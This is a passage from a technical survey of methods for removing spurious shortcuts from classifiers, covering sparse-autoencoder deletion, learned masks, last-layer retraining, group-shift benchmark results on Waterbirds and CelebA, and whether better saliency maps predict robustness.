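SCR also uses labels for the shortcut to choose the directions, so it doesn't test whether a person could recognise an unknown shortcut. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) comes somewhat closer, using a language model instead of a person to judge the directions. The language model rated most of the selected directions as interpretable. Scores with and without its filter correlated at 0.81, so the filter had only a modest effect on which autoencoders did best.

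Karvonen and colleagues found that, for most autoencoder designs, larger dictionaries of directions isolated a shortcut less cleanly. SCR usually fell as they increased the number of directions from about 4,000 to 65,000. They suggest that a large autoencoder splits a broad concept into many narrow ones. One direction for "female" might become separate directions for pronouns, first names and family roles, so deleting one leaves the others. Scores fell even when the researchers allowed more deletions for the larger autoencoders. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow directions together, was an exception and generally improved with size. This advantage did not appear in Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model.

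Chanin later found that SCR is too unreliable for comparisons of this kind. Scores from two single runs must differ by about 0.03 with ten deletions, and about 0.09 with 500, for the difference to be meaningful. For two of four autoencoders, the ten-deletion score fell during training. Chanin also built artificial activations from known directions, which provided a correct dictionary for comparison. It scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. Scores correlated with one measure of true quality at +0.65 with ten deletions, but at −0.64 with 500. One plausible reason is that 500 deletions from an accurate dictionary remove hundreds of unrelated features along with the shortcut.

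Chanin advises against using SCR to evaluate autoencoders. This casts doubt on the ranking of designs in *SAEBench*, including the advantage of the Matryoshka design. The advice matters less for the Bias in Bios experiment, where the evidence is the classifier's accuracy on each group.

### Learned masks over positions and channels

Some methods learn what to remove during training. *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) adds small networks that produce masks at several layers of an image classifier. Each mask has a 0 or a 1 for every position in the layer's grid, and multiplying the layer's output by the mask erases all channels at the positions marked 0. AIM therefore removes regions of a layer's grid rather than individual units, and it chooses them separately for each image.

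The masks learn from the ordinary class labels. At each masked layer, a classifier has to predict the label from the positions that remain. For Waterbirds, Alshami and colleagues added a penalty on the share $r$ of positions that a mask keeps,

$$6\,(r-\tau)^2,$$

and gradually lowered the target $\tau$ from 1 to either 0.35 or 0.25.

With AIM, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 81.6% to between 90.7% and 92.7%, depending on the settings. On the version where the background always matches the label in training, it rose from 39.6% to between 73.6% and 78.1%. AIM's extra layers may account for some of the gain, since the baseline network doesn't have them. The gain does not seem to require a more localised saliency map. In one setting, the share of Grad-CAM saliency on the bird fell from 68.3% to 63.0%, while worst-group accuracy rose by nine points.

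In the fully matched version, the images and labels fit a background task as well as a bird task, so AIM's result there must come from a built-in bias towards birds. The limit on the mask's size explains only part of this bias, because a quarter of the positions is plenty for recognising a forest. The networks also start from ImageNet training, where most labels name objects, and this probably makes the bird's features easier to use. If so, AIM could do harm on a task where the background is the core feature.

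Pei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization*, mask channels instead. Their method averages each channel over the image to get a vector $z$, and a small network computes a gate between 0 and 1 for every channel:

$$g=\sigma\big(W_2\,\text{ReLU}(\text{BN}(W_1z))\big),\qquad \hat z=z\odot g.$$

BN rescales the values within each batch, and $\sigma$ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. One penalty pushes the gates towards zero. Two other terms make the gated channels less informative about where an image came from and more informative about its class. The method therefore requires a label for the source of each training image, such as the hospital, and it treats whatever identifies the source as spurious.

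Pei and colleagues tested their method on tumour detection in tissue images from several hospitals (Camelyon17) and on photos of animals from new camera sites (iWildCam). Applying group DRO to features from their method instead of ERM features raised accuracy from 76.1% to 86.2% on the tissue images and from 28.5% to 33.1% on the animal photos. The training loss also includes terms that make the features insensitive to changes in image style. No experiment tests the gates alone, so it is unknown how much they contribute to these gains.

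A network can also keep using a channel whose gate is small. If a gate shrinks from 1 to 0.1 and the next layer's weight grows tenfold, the output stays the same while the penalty on the gates falls. This can't happen with a hard 0-or-1 mask like AIM's.

### Selecting raw inputs by sparse training

Sparse training can also remove inputs before they reach the network. LassoNet adds a linear path to an ordinary network $f_W$, so the model computes $\theta^\top x+f_W(x)$. It minimises the prediction loss plus a penalty on the linear weights, under a constraint for every input $j$:

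$$\min_{\theta,W}\ \mathcal L(\theta,W)+\lambda\sum_j\|\theta_j\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|W^{(1)}_j\|_\infty\le M\|\theta_j\|_2.$$

Here $W^{(1)}_j$ holds the weights from input $j$ to the first hidden layer. When the penalty pushes $\theta_j$ to zero, the constraint forces those weights to zero too, and the model can no longer use that input.

In *Adversarial LassoNet*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) move each input a small distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases its loss fastest, then train on a weighted mix of the losses on the original and altered inputs. They assume that predictions based on spurious features are more fragile, so training this way will tend to remove those features.

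They tested this on ColoredMNIST, where the colour of a digit predicts its label in training but not in the shifted test set. LassoNet and the new method both discarded about 97% of the inputs. Test accuracy was 47.3% for LassoNet and 51.7% for the new method, with standard deviations of 4.9 and 2.7 points over five runs, so the evidence of a difference is weak. Both scores would also be close to guessing in the usual two-class version of this task.

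Removing pixels works poorly when the shortcut is colour. Suppose that each digit appears in either the red or the green channel of the image. Discarding every red input hides the shape of the red digits but not their colour, because an image with nothing in the green channel must contain a red digit. The model would keep the shortcut and lose the core feature, the digit's shape, for half of the images.

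Input selection makes more sense when each input always has the same meaning, as in a table of measurements. Huang and colleagues also used it to screen for lung cancer with light spectra from 87 people, where each input is the intensity at one point of the spectrum. Test accuracy rose from 72.1% to 76.4%, but the test set was a fifth of the data, or about 17 people, so the gain is less than one extra correct diagnosis.

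### When deleting a unit does not remove the shortcut

One unit can carry both the core feature and the shortcut. Let $c$ be the core feature and $b$ the background, and suppose that two neurons compute

$$u_1=c+b,\qquad u_2=c-b.$$

Deleting either neuron leaves a mixture of the two features, and deleting both neurons removes both features. But the sum $u_1+u_2$ depends only on $c$ and the difference $u_1-u_2$ depends only on $b$, so projecting out the direction $(1,-1)$ removes the background and keeps the bird. Retraining the last layer on balanced data can also find the sum. If the network had only the first neuron, no deletion or projection at that layer could separate the features.

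Sparse autoencoders are meant to find such directions, but *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that an autoencoder with too few directions mixes correlated features together. A core feature and its shortcut are by definition correlated in the training data, so an autoencoder trained only on that data may combine the two features the developer wants to separate. Training it on broader data, as is usual for language model autoencoders, should reduce the problem.

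A unit can also be useful for one class and misleading for another, like the flower unit that is core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly". In that case it is better to zero only the unit's weight to "monarch butterfly" than to delete the unit for every class.

Shortcuts spread over many units are also difficult, because each unit contributes so little. Suppose the water in the background contributes 3 to a score through 100 units, each contributing 0.03, while the bird contributes 2 through a single unit. The bird's unit has by far the largest attribution, and each water unit looks negligible. Deleting ten water units lowers the background's contribution only from 3 to 2.7, which is still more than the bird's. Scoring the 100 units as a group would reveal the background's larger contribution, but someone first has to recognise that they belong together.

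Finally, later layers may recover what an earlier deletion removed. In many networks, connections that skip layers carry the same information along several paths. Even at a single layer, removing a direction need not remove the information. Let $b$ be $+1$ or $-1$, let $r$ be a random sign independent of $b$, and suppose that three neurons compute

$$h_1=b,\qquad h_2=br,\qquad h_3=r.$$

After $h_1$ is deleted, neither of the other two neurons is correlated with $b$. A linear classifier fitted in the usual way, by logistic regression, therefore gives both a weight of zero and predicts $b$ no better than chance. But $h_2h_3=br^2=b$, so a later layer that can approximate a product can still recover the shortcut perfectly. A developer who checked the deletion by fitting a linear classifier at the same layer would wrongly conclude that it had worked.

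Spurious information can also reach the classifier through $\varepsilon(h)$, the part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. SHIFT deletes learned directions but leaves $\varepsilon(h)$ in place, and no one can inspect it the way they can inspect those directions. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) maps the units behind a Bias in Bios classifier with two different autoencoders, and both maps include unexplained parts that affect the classifier's answer.

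Further training after a deletion makes the network more likely to relearn the shortcut, because the shortcut still predicts the labels. This did not happen in the experiment by Marks and colleagues, where the classifier's answers matched gender 54% of the time before further training and 52% after. A developer can check for relearning in other networks by changing the shortcut in the input and seeing whether the output changes, which tests every route through the network at once.

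## Results on Waterbirds and similar group-shift benchmarks

Saliency-based penalties, image edits and changes inside the network can all raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds above that of ERM. But so can several methods that never compute a saliency map, some with very little work. Measuring what saliency adds requires comparing methods that receive the same labels for training and for choosing the final model.

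### Two standard methods without saliency

Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed along with Waterbirds, minimises the loss on whichever group is currently worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

In practice, Group DRO gives more weight during training to groups with higher loss. It needs careful tuning because a large network can fit every training image, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups and leaves little to reweight. Izmailov and colleagues found that most of their Group DRO runs had poor worst-group accuracy at the end of training and that early stopping was essential. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 90.6% worst-group accuracy for Group DRO on Waterbirds, but Roder and Schweighofer, who used ordinary validation accuracy to decide when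 to stop training, got only 82.2%.

The other standard method is last-layer retraining. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced it under the name deep feature reweighting (DFR). It has four steps:

1. Train a network by ERM.
2. Discard the last layer and use the rest of the network to compute features for a held-out set of images.
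3. Draw the same number of held-out images from each group, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the class from the features.
4. Repeat the third step with ten random draws and average the weights.

The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images, so each draw contains at most 532 images. The method learns from the validation images, which most other methods use only to choose settings.

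### Worst-group accuracy with the supervision shown

*Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) lists published results separately for methods with and without group labels on the validation set. The paper's method, Learning beyond Classes (LBC), uses a pretrained model to caption the training images and takes the nouns and adjectives as candidate shortcuts. It measures how much the classifier's accuracy within a class depends on each candidate, uses the results to cluster the images, and trains the classifier to distinguish the clusters within each class.

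In the table below, the figures for ERM, *Just Train Twice*, LBC, Group DRO and MaskTune come from that list. The last-layer retraining figures come from *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026). That paper's own method uses gradients to identify a bias in a frozen network and corrects the predictions without retraining.

The table also includes two other recent methods. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents SCER, which adds a penalty to the worst-group loss when the last layer relies on the average difference between backgrounds. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on frozen CLIP features so that birds of the same species get similar features on land and on water. The remaining figures appear in earlier sections.

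| Method | Saliency | Backbone | Information used in training | Information used in model selection | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | ResNet-50 | class labels | class labels | 66.4% | 45.7% |
| *Just Train Twice* | no | ResNet-50 | class labels | class labels | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| *Just Train Twice* | no | ResNet-50 | class labels | group labels | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| LBC | no | ResNet-50 | class labels, automatic captions | automatic captions | 87.3% | 81.2% |
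| LBC | no | ResNet-50 | class labels, automatic captions | group labels | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Group DRO | no | ResNet-50 | group labels | group labels | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | no | ResNet-50 | group labels on held-out images | group labels | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| SCER (2025) | no | ResNet-50 | group labels | group labels | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| SpurCon (2026) | no | frozen CLIP | species, groups guessed from a few labelled images | guessed groups | 87.1% | – |
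| Background swapping (2026) | no | ResNet-50 | rough masks on 287 images | class labels for stopping, group labels for settings | 93.0% | – |
| MaskTune | yes | ResNet-50 | class labels | class labels | 86.4% (corrected data) | 78.0% |
| Decompose-and-Compose | yes | ResNet-50 | class labels | group labels | 92.3% | 81.9% |
| Gradient probes (2026) | yes | ResNet-18 (Waterbirds), ResNet-50 (CelebA) | class labels | class labels | 63.8% | 53.8% |
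| Layer rectification (2026) | yes | ResNet-34 | ten cleaned images | overall accuracy | 69.2% | – |

When only the validation set has group labels, the best saliency-guided method, Decompose-and-Compose, scores 92.3% on Waterbirds and last-layer retraining scores 92.9%, a difference well within the sampling error. On CelebA, Decompose-and-Compose trails last-layer retraining by more than six points. So a developer who already has a few hundred group-labelled images gains little from computing saliency maps on these two benchmarks.

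The evidence for saliency is stronger when no group labels are available. MaskTune reaches 78.0% on CelebA, far above ERM, though LBC reaches 81.2% without saliency. Their Waterbirds scores are not comparable because MaskTune's comes from the corrected images. Training on generated images may now work better than either method. *SAGE* (2026) reports beating the best competitor without group labels by 0.8 points on Waterbirds and 7.7 on CelebA, though it takes the competitors' scores from their papers instead of rerunning the methods.

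The gradient probes and layer rectification score much lower, but they change the model far less. The gradient probes change no weights and still add 18 points to a weak ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and 10 points on CelebA.

The same method can also score very differently in two papers. Zheng and colleagues list last-layer retraining at 80.2% on Waterbirds and 69.4% on CelebA, even with group labels for validation. Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining on images already used to train the network works much worse than retraining on held-out images, which may explain the gap.

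### Choosing a model with group labels

Developers usually train many versions of a network, with different settings and numbers of epochs, and keep the one that does best on the validation set. Choosing the version with the highest worst-group accuracy requires group labels for that set, even when training uses none.

In the two rows for *Just Train Twice*, worst-group accuracy falls from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA when group labels aren't used for model selection, leaving it below ERM on both datasets. The method requires choosing when to stop training the first model, so that its errors are mostly exceptions to the shortcut, and how heavily to weight those errors. Ordinary validation accuracy is a poor guide to either choice.

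Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured this disadvantage more broadly in *Change is Hard*. They trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 data sets. On six of these data sets, they compared rules for deciding when to stop training against the stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy.

| Rule for choosing the stopping point | Loss on CelebA | Average loss on six data sets |
|---|---|---|
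| Highest accuracy on the worst class | 5.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Highest accuracy averaged over classes | 4.4 points | 2.7 points |
| Highest AUROC | 12.2 points | 8.4 points |
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 points | 15.0 points |

The rule based on the worst class is attractive because it requires only the ordinary labels, but it doesn't work well for every method. With this rule and no group labels, *Just Train Twice* scored 71.2% on Waterbirds, two points above ERM, and 48.3% on CelebA, nine points below ERM.

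The Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, which help even without its group labels. When Yang and colleagues withheld those labels, last-layer retraining could balance only the classes. It still reached 89.0% on Waterbirds, where balancing the classes also balances the groups, but only 73.7% on CelebA, where the validation set is about as skewed as the training set.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) evaluates methods without group labels using the network from the last epoch, and uses a symbol to mark methods that choose an epoch by worst-group accuracy. All methods share the same optimiser settings on each data set, which makes the comparison fairer, though these settings may suit some methods better than others.

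Average accuracies also need care when compared across papers, because some papers average over the test images and others weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. For one linear classifier on CLIP features, Nadir and colleagues report a Waterbirds average of 89.0% by the first method and 97.4% by the second, and a worst-group accuracy of 58.1%. The weighted average, which *Peel, Don't Whack* uses for Waterbirds, also gives no weight to any group missing from the training set.

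### How much of the network has to change

Last-layer retraining works well on Waterbirds because an ERM network already recognises the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this by training ResNet-50s on several versions of the data and testing each one on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
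|---|---|---|
| Background matches the label in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the label in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the label in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When the misleading background is removed from the test images, a network trained on the standard data classifies birds almost as well as one trained on balanced data. Erasing the background during training may do little for robustness, since a network trained only on images without backgrounds (last row) is hardly more robust to misleading backgrounds than an ordinary network. Training on images of each kind of bird on both kinds of background works much better.

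Izmailov and colleagues then tested whether Group DRO learns better features than ERM. Worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for Group DRO before retraining, and 91.1% and 90.0% after they retrained the last layer of both networks on the same balanced images. Nearly all of Group DRO's advantage had come from how the last layer weighted the features. They found much the same on their other data sets.

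ERM is therefore too weak a baseline for a saliency method that changes the whole network, such as the Ross loss or MaskTune. A better test would retrain the last layer of both the ERM network and the saliency-corrected network on the same balanced data. If the two then scored the same, the saliency method would only have reweighted features that ERM had already learned. Decompose-and-Compose works by such reweighting, since it retrains only the last layer.

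This finding has several limits, the first of which is that the core feature can be hard to recover. Kirichenko and colleagues found this in experiments on images made by joining two pictures, when the shortcut was a simple digit, the core feature was a photograph of a car or truck, and the two always agreed in training. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can also discard core information before its last layer. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Yang and colleagues found that rebalancing the last layer added 8.1 points on data sets with mainly spurious correlations, but gave no gain on data sets where the main problem was that some attributes were rare.

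Retraining can also leave part of the shortcut in place. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to the ISIC skin images, after pasting coloured patches onto some cancerous lesions to create the missing group. Some units with a large weight in the new last layer responded to the lesion when there was no patch, and to the patch when there was one. Accuracy on cancerous lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. Le and colleagues report a 21-point gain in worst-group accuracy because they define the worst group as the one that was worst under ERM. The usual definition takes the lowest group accuracy after retraining, here that of benign lesions without a patch, which makes the gain 13 points.

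A network with a corrected last layer may also be unsafe to reuse. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) trained a network on CelebA with Group DRO and reached 86.3% worst-group accuracy. They then froze the rest of the network and trained a new last layer on the original, skewed data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, about the same as the 40.0% they got with ERM features. When they added a penalty that pulls together the average features of men and women with the same hair colour, it was 64.1%. Changing the whole network can therefore help when someone later reuses its features with skewed data, even if it adds little to the original classifier's score.

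### When the training data contain no exceptions

Some data sets, like the ISIC images, have no exceptions. The table gives worst-group accuracy from Roder and Schweighofer's experiments with and without the 240 exceptions in Waterbirds. It also includes results for three methods from other papers, which used versions of Waterbirds where the background always matches the label.

| Method | How it learns what matters | Exceptions in training | No exceptions |
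|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | group labels | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Factual and counterfactual edits | exact bird outlines | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Background swapping | rough masks on 287 images | 93.0% | 92.2% |
| GALS | text prompt, CLIP saliency | 76.5% | 56.7% |
| Superclass guidance | text prompt, CLIP saliency | 85.6% | 83.0% |
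| AIM | class labels, learned masks | 90.7–92.7% | 73.6–78.1% |

The two rows that use CLIP saliency come from Petryk and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues. Saliency has its clearest advantage in this setting, where both methods do far better than Group DRO and last-layer retraining. When each class has only one background, the classifier can still learn what matters from the prompt but not from group labels.

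Last-layer retraining drops to 15.1% because, with no image in which bird and background disagree, nothing trains the new layer to rely on the bird rather than the background. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network trained without such exceptions still recognises birds on a grey background 94% of the time, so the features are there. Retraining would probably work much better if the training set lacked exceptions but a developer could collect a few hundred for the held-out set.

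Roder and Schweighofer found the same pattern on a synthetic vehicle dataset whose test images swap the classes' surroundings. Last-layer retraining scored 9.2% and Group DRO 4.8%, about as low as ERM, while background swapping scored 87.2%. They also tested a recent vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, on Waterbirds without training it on the task. Even when instructed to ignore the background, it had a worst-group accuracy of only 70.6%.

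### Why Waterbirds suits methods that separate regions

Waterbirds images are made by pasting birds onto unrelated scenes, so an exact outline separates the core feature (the bird) from the shortcut (the background). Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's class scores for a whole image are roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Under these conditions, suppressing the background removes most of the shortcut and leaves the bird's contribution intact.

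CelebA has no such boundary between hair colour and gender, because hair is itself a cue to gender and the other cues are in the face right beside it. Women make up 94% of the blond people in the data, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Saliency-guided methods are further behind on CelebA, at 78.0% for MaskTune and 81.9% for Decompose-and-Compose, compared with 88% to 91% for the methods that use group labels most fully. If the test set has the same proportions, it contains about 170 blond men, and the standard error for that group is 2.5 to 3 points. The gap is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

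Much of the saliency-guided methods' gain on CelebA may come from balancing the classes rather than from locating the shortcut. Blond people are a minority of the training set, so an ERM network tends to predict "not blond" when an image is ambiguous. Yang and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 74.1% just by sampling blond and non-blond images equally often, without group labels. Balancing the classes on Waterbirds raised it by less than one percentage point. Decompose-and-Compose also balances the classes on CelebA, so part of its gain there probably comes from that step.

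Waterbirds is also easy for any network with standard pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, fitted a new last layer on balanced Waterbirds validation images, and reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy. Training the rest of the network on Waterbirds raised this only to 92.9%. A larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet that has many of the bird species as classes, scored 94.0% without training the earlier layers on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of how well a method learns features. When a saliency method reaches 92% on this benchmark, most of that accuracy may come from ImageNet pretraining.

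### Whether the benchmarks agree

These benchmarks do not seem to measure one general ability, since methods that do well on one do not always do well on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared methods' scores across benchmarks, using results published by Yang and colleagues. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA, and were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in six kinds of context. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

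That contrast depends on what information the methods receive. When no method has group labels, last-layer retraining ranks first on both data sets in Yang and colleagues' results. NICO++ also poses different difficulties, mainly rare contexts and combinations that never appear in training, and Yang and colleagues do not count it among the data sets with spurious correlations. Across their experiments, existing methods consistently beat ERM on spurious correlations and unbalanced classes, but did worse than ERM when the test set contained attributes that were missing from training.

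Bell and colleagues propose three conditions for a useful benchmark. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should rank methods in much the same way as benchmarks of similar difficulty. They measure the difficulty that comes from the shortcut by

$$K=\log\frac{P(Y\mid X,\,M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y\mid X,\,M_{\text{ERM}})},$$

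where $X$ and $Y$ are the images and labels of the worst test group, and the reweighted model gives each group equal total weight in training. A high value means that discouraging the shortcut makes the correct labels much more probable. $K$ is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 0.18 for MetaShift and −0.47 for NICO++.

Waterbirds and CelebA meet all three conditions, although Bell and colleagues argue against using CelebA as a benchmark because of its binary gender labels. The original images of the Background Challenge meet none. Waterbirds also ties for the highest score for agreement with similar benchmarks, but the tie is with Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds that Bell and colleagues made by replacing the land and water scenes with urban and rural ones. Two nearly identical benchmarks should agree, so this score is weaker evidence than it looks.

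For a developer with a new data set, they recommend computing $K$ and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. On five of eight data sets, this did at least as well as choosing one method by its average over benchmarks. It was never more than 1.1 points better, and on MetaShift it was nearly eight points worse. Computing $K$ also requires group labels.

None of the 20 methods that Yang and colleagues compared uses saliency to find or suppress a shortcut. The evidence for saliency-guided methods comes mostly from separate papers, each with its own baselines, settings and data sets. A high score on Waterbirds is reasonable evidence that such a method can suppress a background that occupies its own region of the image, but it is a poor predictor of how the method will do on a different kind of shortcut, because results disagree across benchmarks.

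## Whether better saliency maps mean more robust models

Saliency penalties are based on the assumption that moving a classifier's saliency from the lake to the bird makes the classifier rely on the bird, and therefore do better when the lake is misleading. Some results so far fit this assumption poorly. In the digit experiments of Friedrich and colleagues, the Ross loss removed all the input-gradient saliency from the patch, but other saliency scores for the patch stayed well above zero. In one setting on Waterbirds, AIM raised worst-group accuracy by nine points even though the share of Grad-CAM saliency on the bird fell.

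A saliency map's *plausibility* is how well it agrees with the region a person says should matter, and its *fidelity* is how well it reflects what the model's output depends on. If a network diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital tag, a faithful map highlights the tag, even though a map that highlights the lungs would be more plausible. A saliency penalty trains the model to produce plausible maps, but a plausible map is evidence of a better model only if it is also faithful.

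### Crosses and chest X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested the assumption directly, having started out believing it. They compared ERM with five methods that use annotation masks. Two of these, GradMask and the Ross loss, penalise input gradients outside the mask. The other three use a copy of each image, $x_{\text{masked}}$, in which the pixels outside the mask are in random order. Masked training uses only these copies, although the test images are ordinary ones. ActDiff trains on ordinary images and adds the penalty

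$$\lambda\,\big\|o(x_{\text{masked}})-o(x)\big\|_2,$$

where $o$ stands for the activations in a late layer. This pushes the network to respond to an image as it would if the surroundings carried no information. An adversarial variant trains a second network to tell the two sets of activations apart, and trains the classifier to make that impossible.

Viviano and colleagues scored each map by keeping its most salient pixels, as many as the mask contains, and computing their intersection over union (IoU) with the mask. IoU is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. A perfect map scores 1, and a random map scores about $a/(2-a)$, where $a$ is the share of the image the mask covers. A random map therefore scores about 0.33 when the mask covers half the image and 0.05 when it covers a tenth, so scores from tasks with masks of different sizes are not comparable.

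In the first task, which was synthetic, the network has to count the crosses in an image. There are one or two, and they can be anywhere. In the 500 training images, a small box is in the bottom right corner when there are two crosses and in the bottom left when there is one. In the test images the corners are reversed. The ERM networks relied on the box and had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked nearly every pair of images the wrong way round. The penalties prevented this, although GradMask and the Ross loss trained unstably and never reached the best results. Across training runs, networks with better maps had a higher AUROC, consistent with the assumption. Masked training was an exception even here, because its networks counted the crosses correctly while their maps still highlighted the box.

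The other two tasks used real chest X-rays. In the site task, the network detects an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients come from one of two hospital collections in the training set and from the other in the test set. The mask is a circle that leaves out the edges of the image, where the two collections differ visibly. In the view task, the network detects pneumonia, and the shortcut is whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from the front or the back. Again, 90% of the sick patients have one view in training and the other in testing. The masks are boxes that mark the signs of pneumonia.

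The table shows averages over ten runs, with standard deviations for the shifted test sets. The IoU is for input gradients. The "no shift" columns come from networks trained and tested on data in which site or view was unrelated to disease.

| Method | Site: AUROC | Site: IoU | Site: AUROC, no shift | View: AUROC | View: IoU | View: AUROC, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
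| Masked training | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 ± 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Ross loss | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

On the site task, GradMask improved the saliency map and slightly raised AUROC. But masked training raised AUROC at least as much without improving the input-gradient map. Both gains are only about two standard errors, so this task alone is weak evidence either way.

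The view task gives stronger evidence. ActDiff raised AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68, but its maps got worse under all three saliency methods that Viviano and colleagues tried (input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion). GradMask produced the best maps, but its AUROC of 0.49 is no better than guessing. That is still much better than the original 0.20, when the network ranked patients mostly by view. Someone who chose among these networks by their maps would have picked GradMask over the much more accurate ActDiff. Across all runs on the two X-ray tasks, Viviano and colleagues found no positive relation between IoU and AUROC.

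Using the masks also hurt performance when there was no shift to correct. Masked training reduced AUROC on the view task from 0.76 to 0.50, and ActDiff reduced it on both tasks. When Viviano and colleagues allowed much weaker ActDiff penalties, ActDiff no longer reduced AUROC on the site task, but AUROC on the view task rose only from 0.60 to 0.61.

The wider search also makes it less clear why ActDiff worked. On the shifted view task, the search selected a penalty strength of about $10^{-12}$, and ActDiff still reached an AUROC of 0.71. A term multiplied by a trillionth seems unlikely to change the training much, though Viviano and colleagues suspect that the penalty is powerful even at tiny strengths because the boxes are small. Some other difference seems a more likely cause, such as the learning rate, which was several hundred times lower than for ERM, although the search for ERM settings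 covered the same range. The result still shows that robustness can improve while the maps get worse, but it is weaker evidence about whether matching activations caused the improvement.

The gains also depended on how the researchers chose their settings. They used validation images in which the shortcut was reversed, as in the test set. When they gave the validation set the same skew as the training set and fixed the penalty strength at 1, masked training had the best AUROC on the view task, at 0.43, compared with 0.37 for ERM and 0.33 for ActDiff. On the site task, masked training and GradMask kept their advantage, at 0.78 and 0.74 compared with 0.64. Viviano and colleagues therefore recommend validating on data from a different environment, which doesn't require knowing exactly how the environments differ.

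They want evidence from other settings before anyone concludes that map quality and robustness are unrelated, because their data sets were small, the shifts were large, and both real tasks were medical. They also point out that a filter learned from pixels inside the mask can respond to similar patterns outside it, and that none of the methods removes a shortcut inside the mask.

### Three planted shortcuts

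A later experiment tested more kinds of shortcut and measured reliance on them directly. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing from ten classes onto small photographs and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the top left corner, the subject of the background photograph, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. In the shifted test set it was random, so it matched 10% of the time.

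They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer, adding one of four objectives to the usual loss. All four use the exact outline of the garment.

| Objective | What it adds to training |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | the garment alone on a plain background, with its usual label |
| Uncertainty | the image with the garment covered, for which every class should be equally likely |
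| Invariance | a penalty on input-gradient saliency outside the garment |
| Alignment | a penalty on any mismatch between the saliency map and the outline |

Sufficiency and uncertainty change the network's input images, while invariance and alignment constrain its saliency. The two saliency constraints increased the average share of saliency on the garment by up to 14 percentage points, but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The gains were largest for the coloured square and for backgrounds that matched the class 95% of the time. No objective made a notable difference when the training set had no shortcut.

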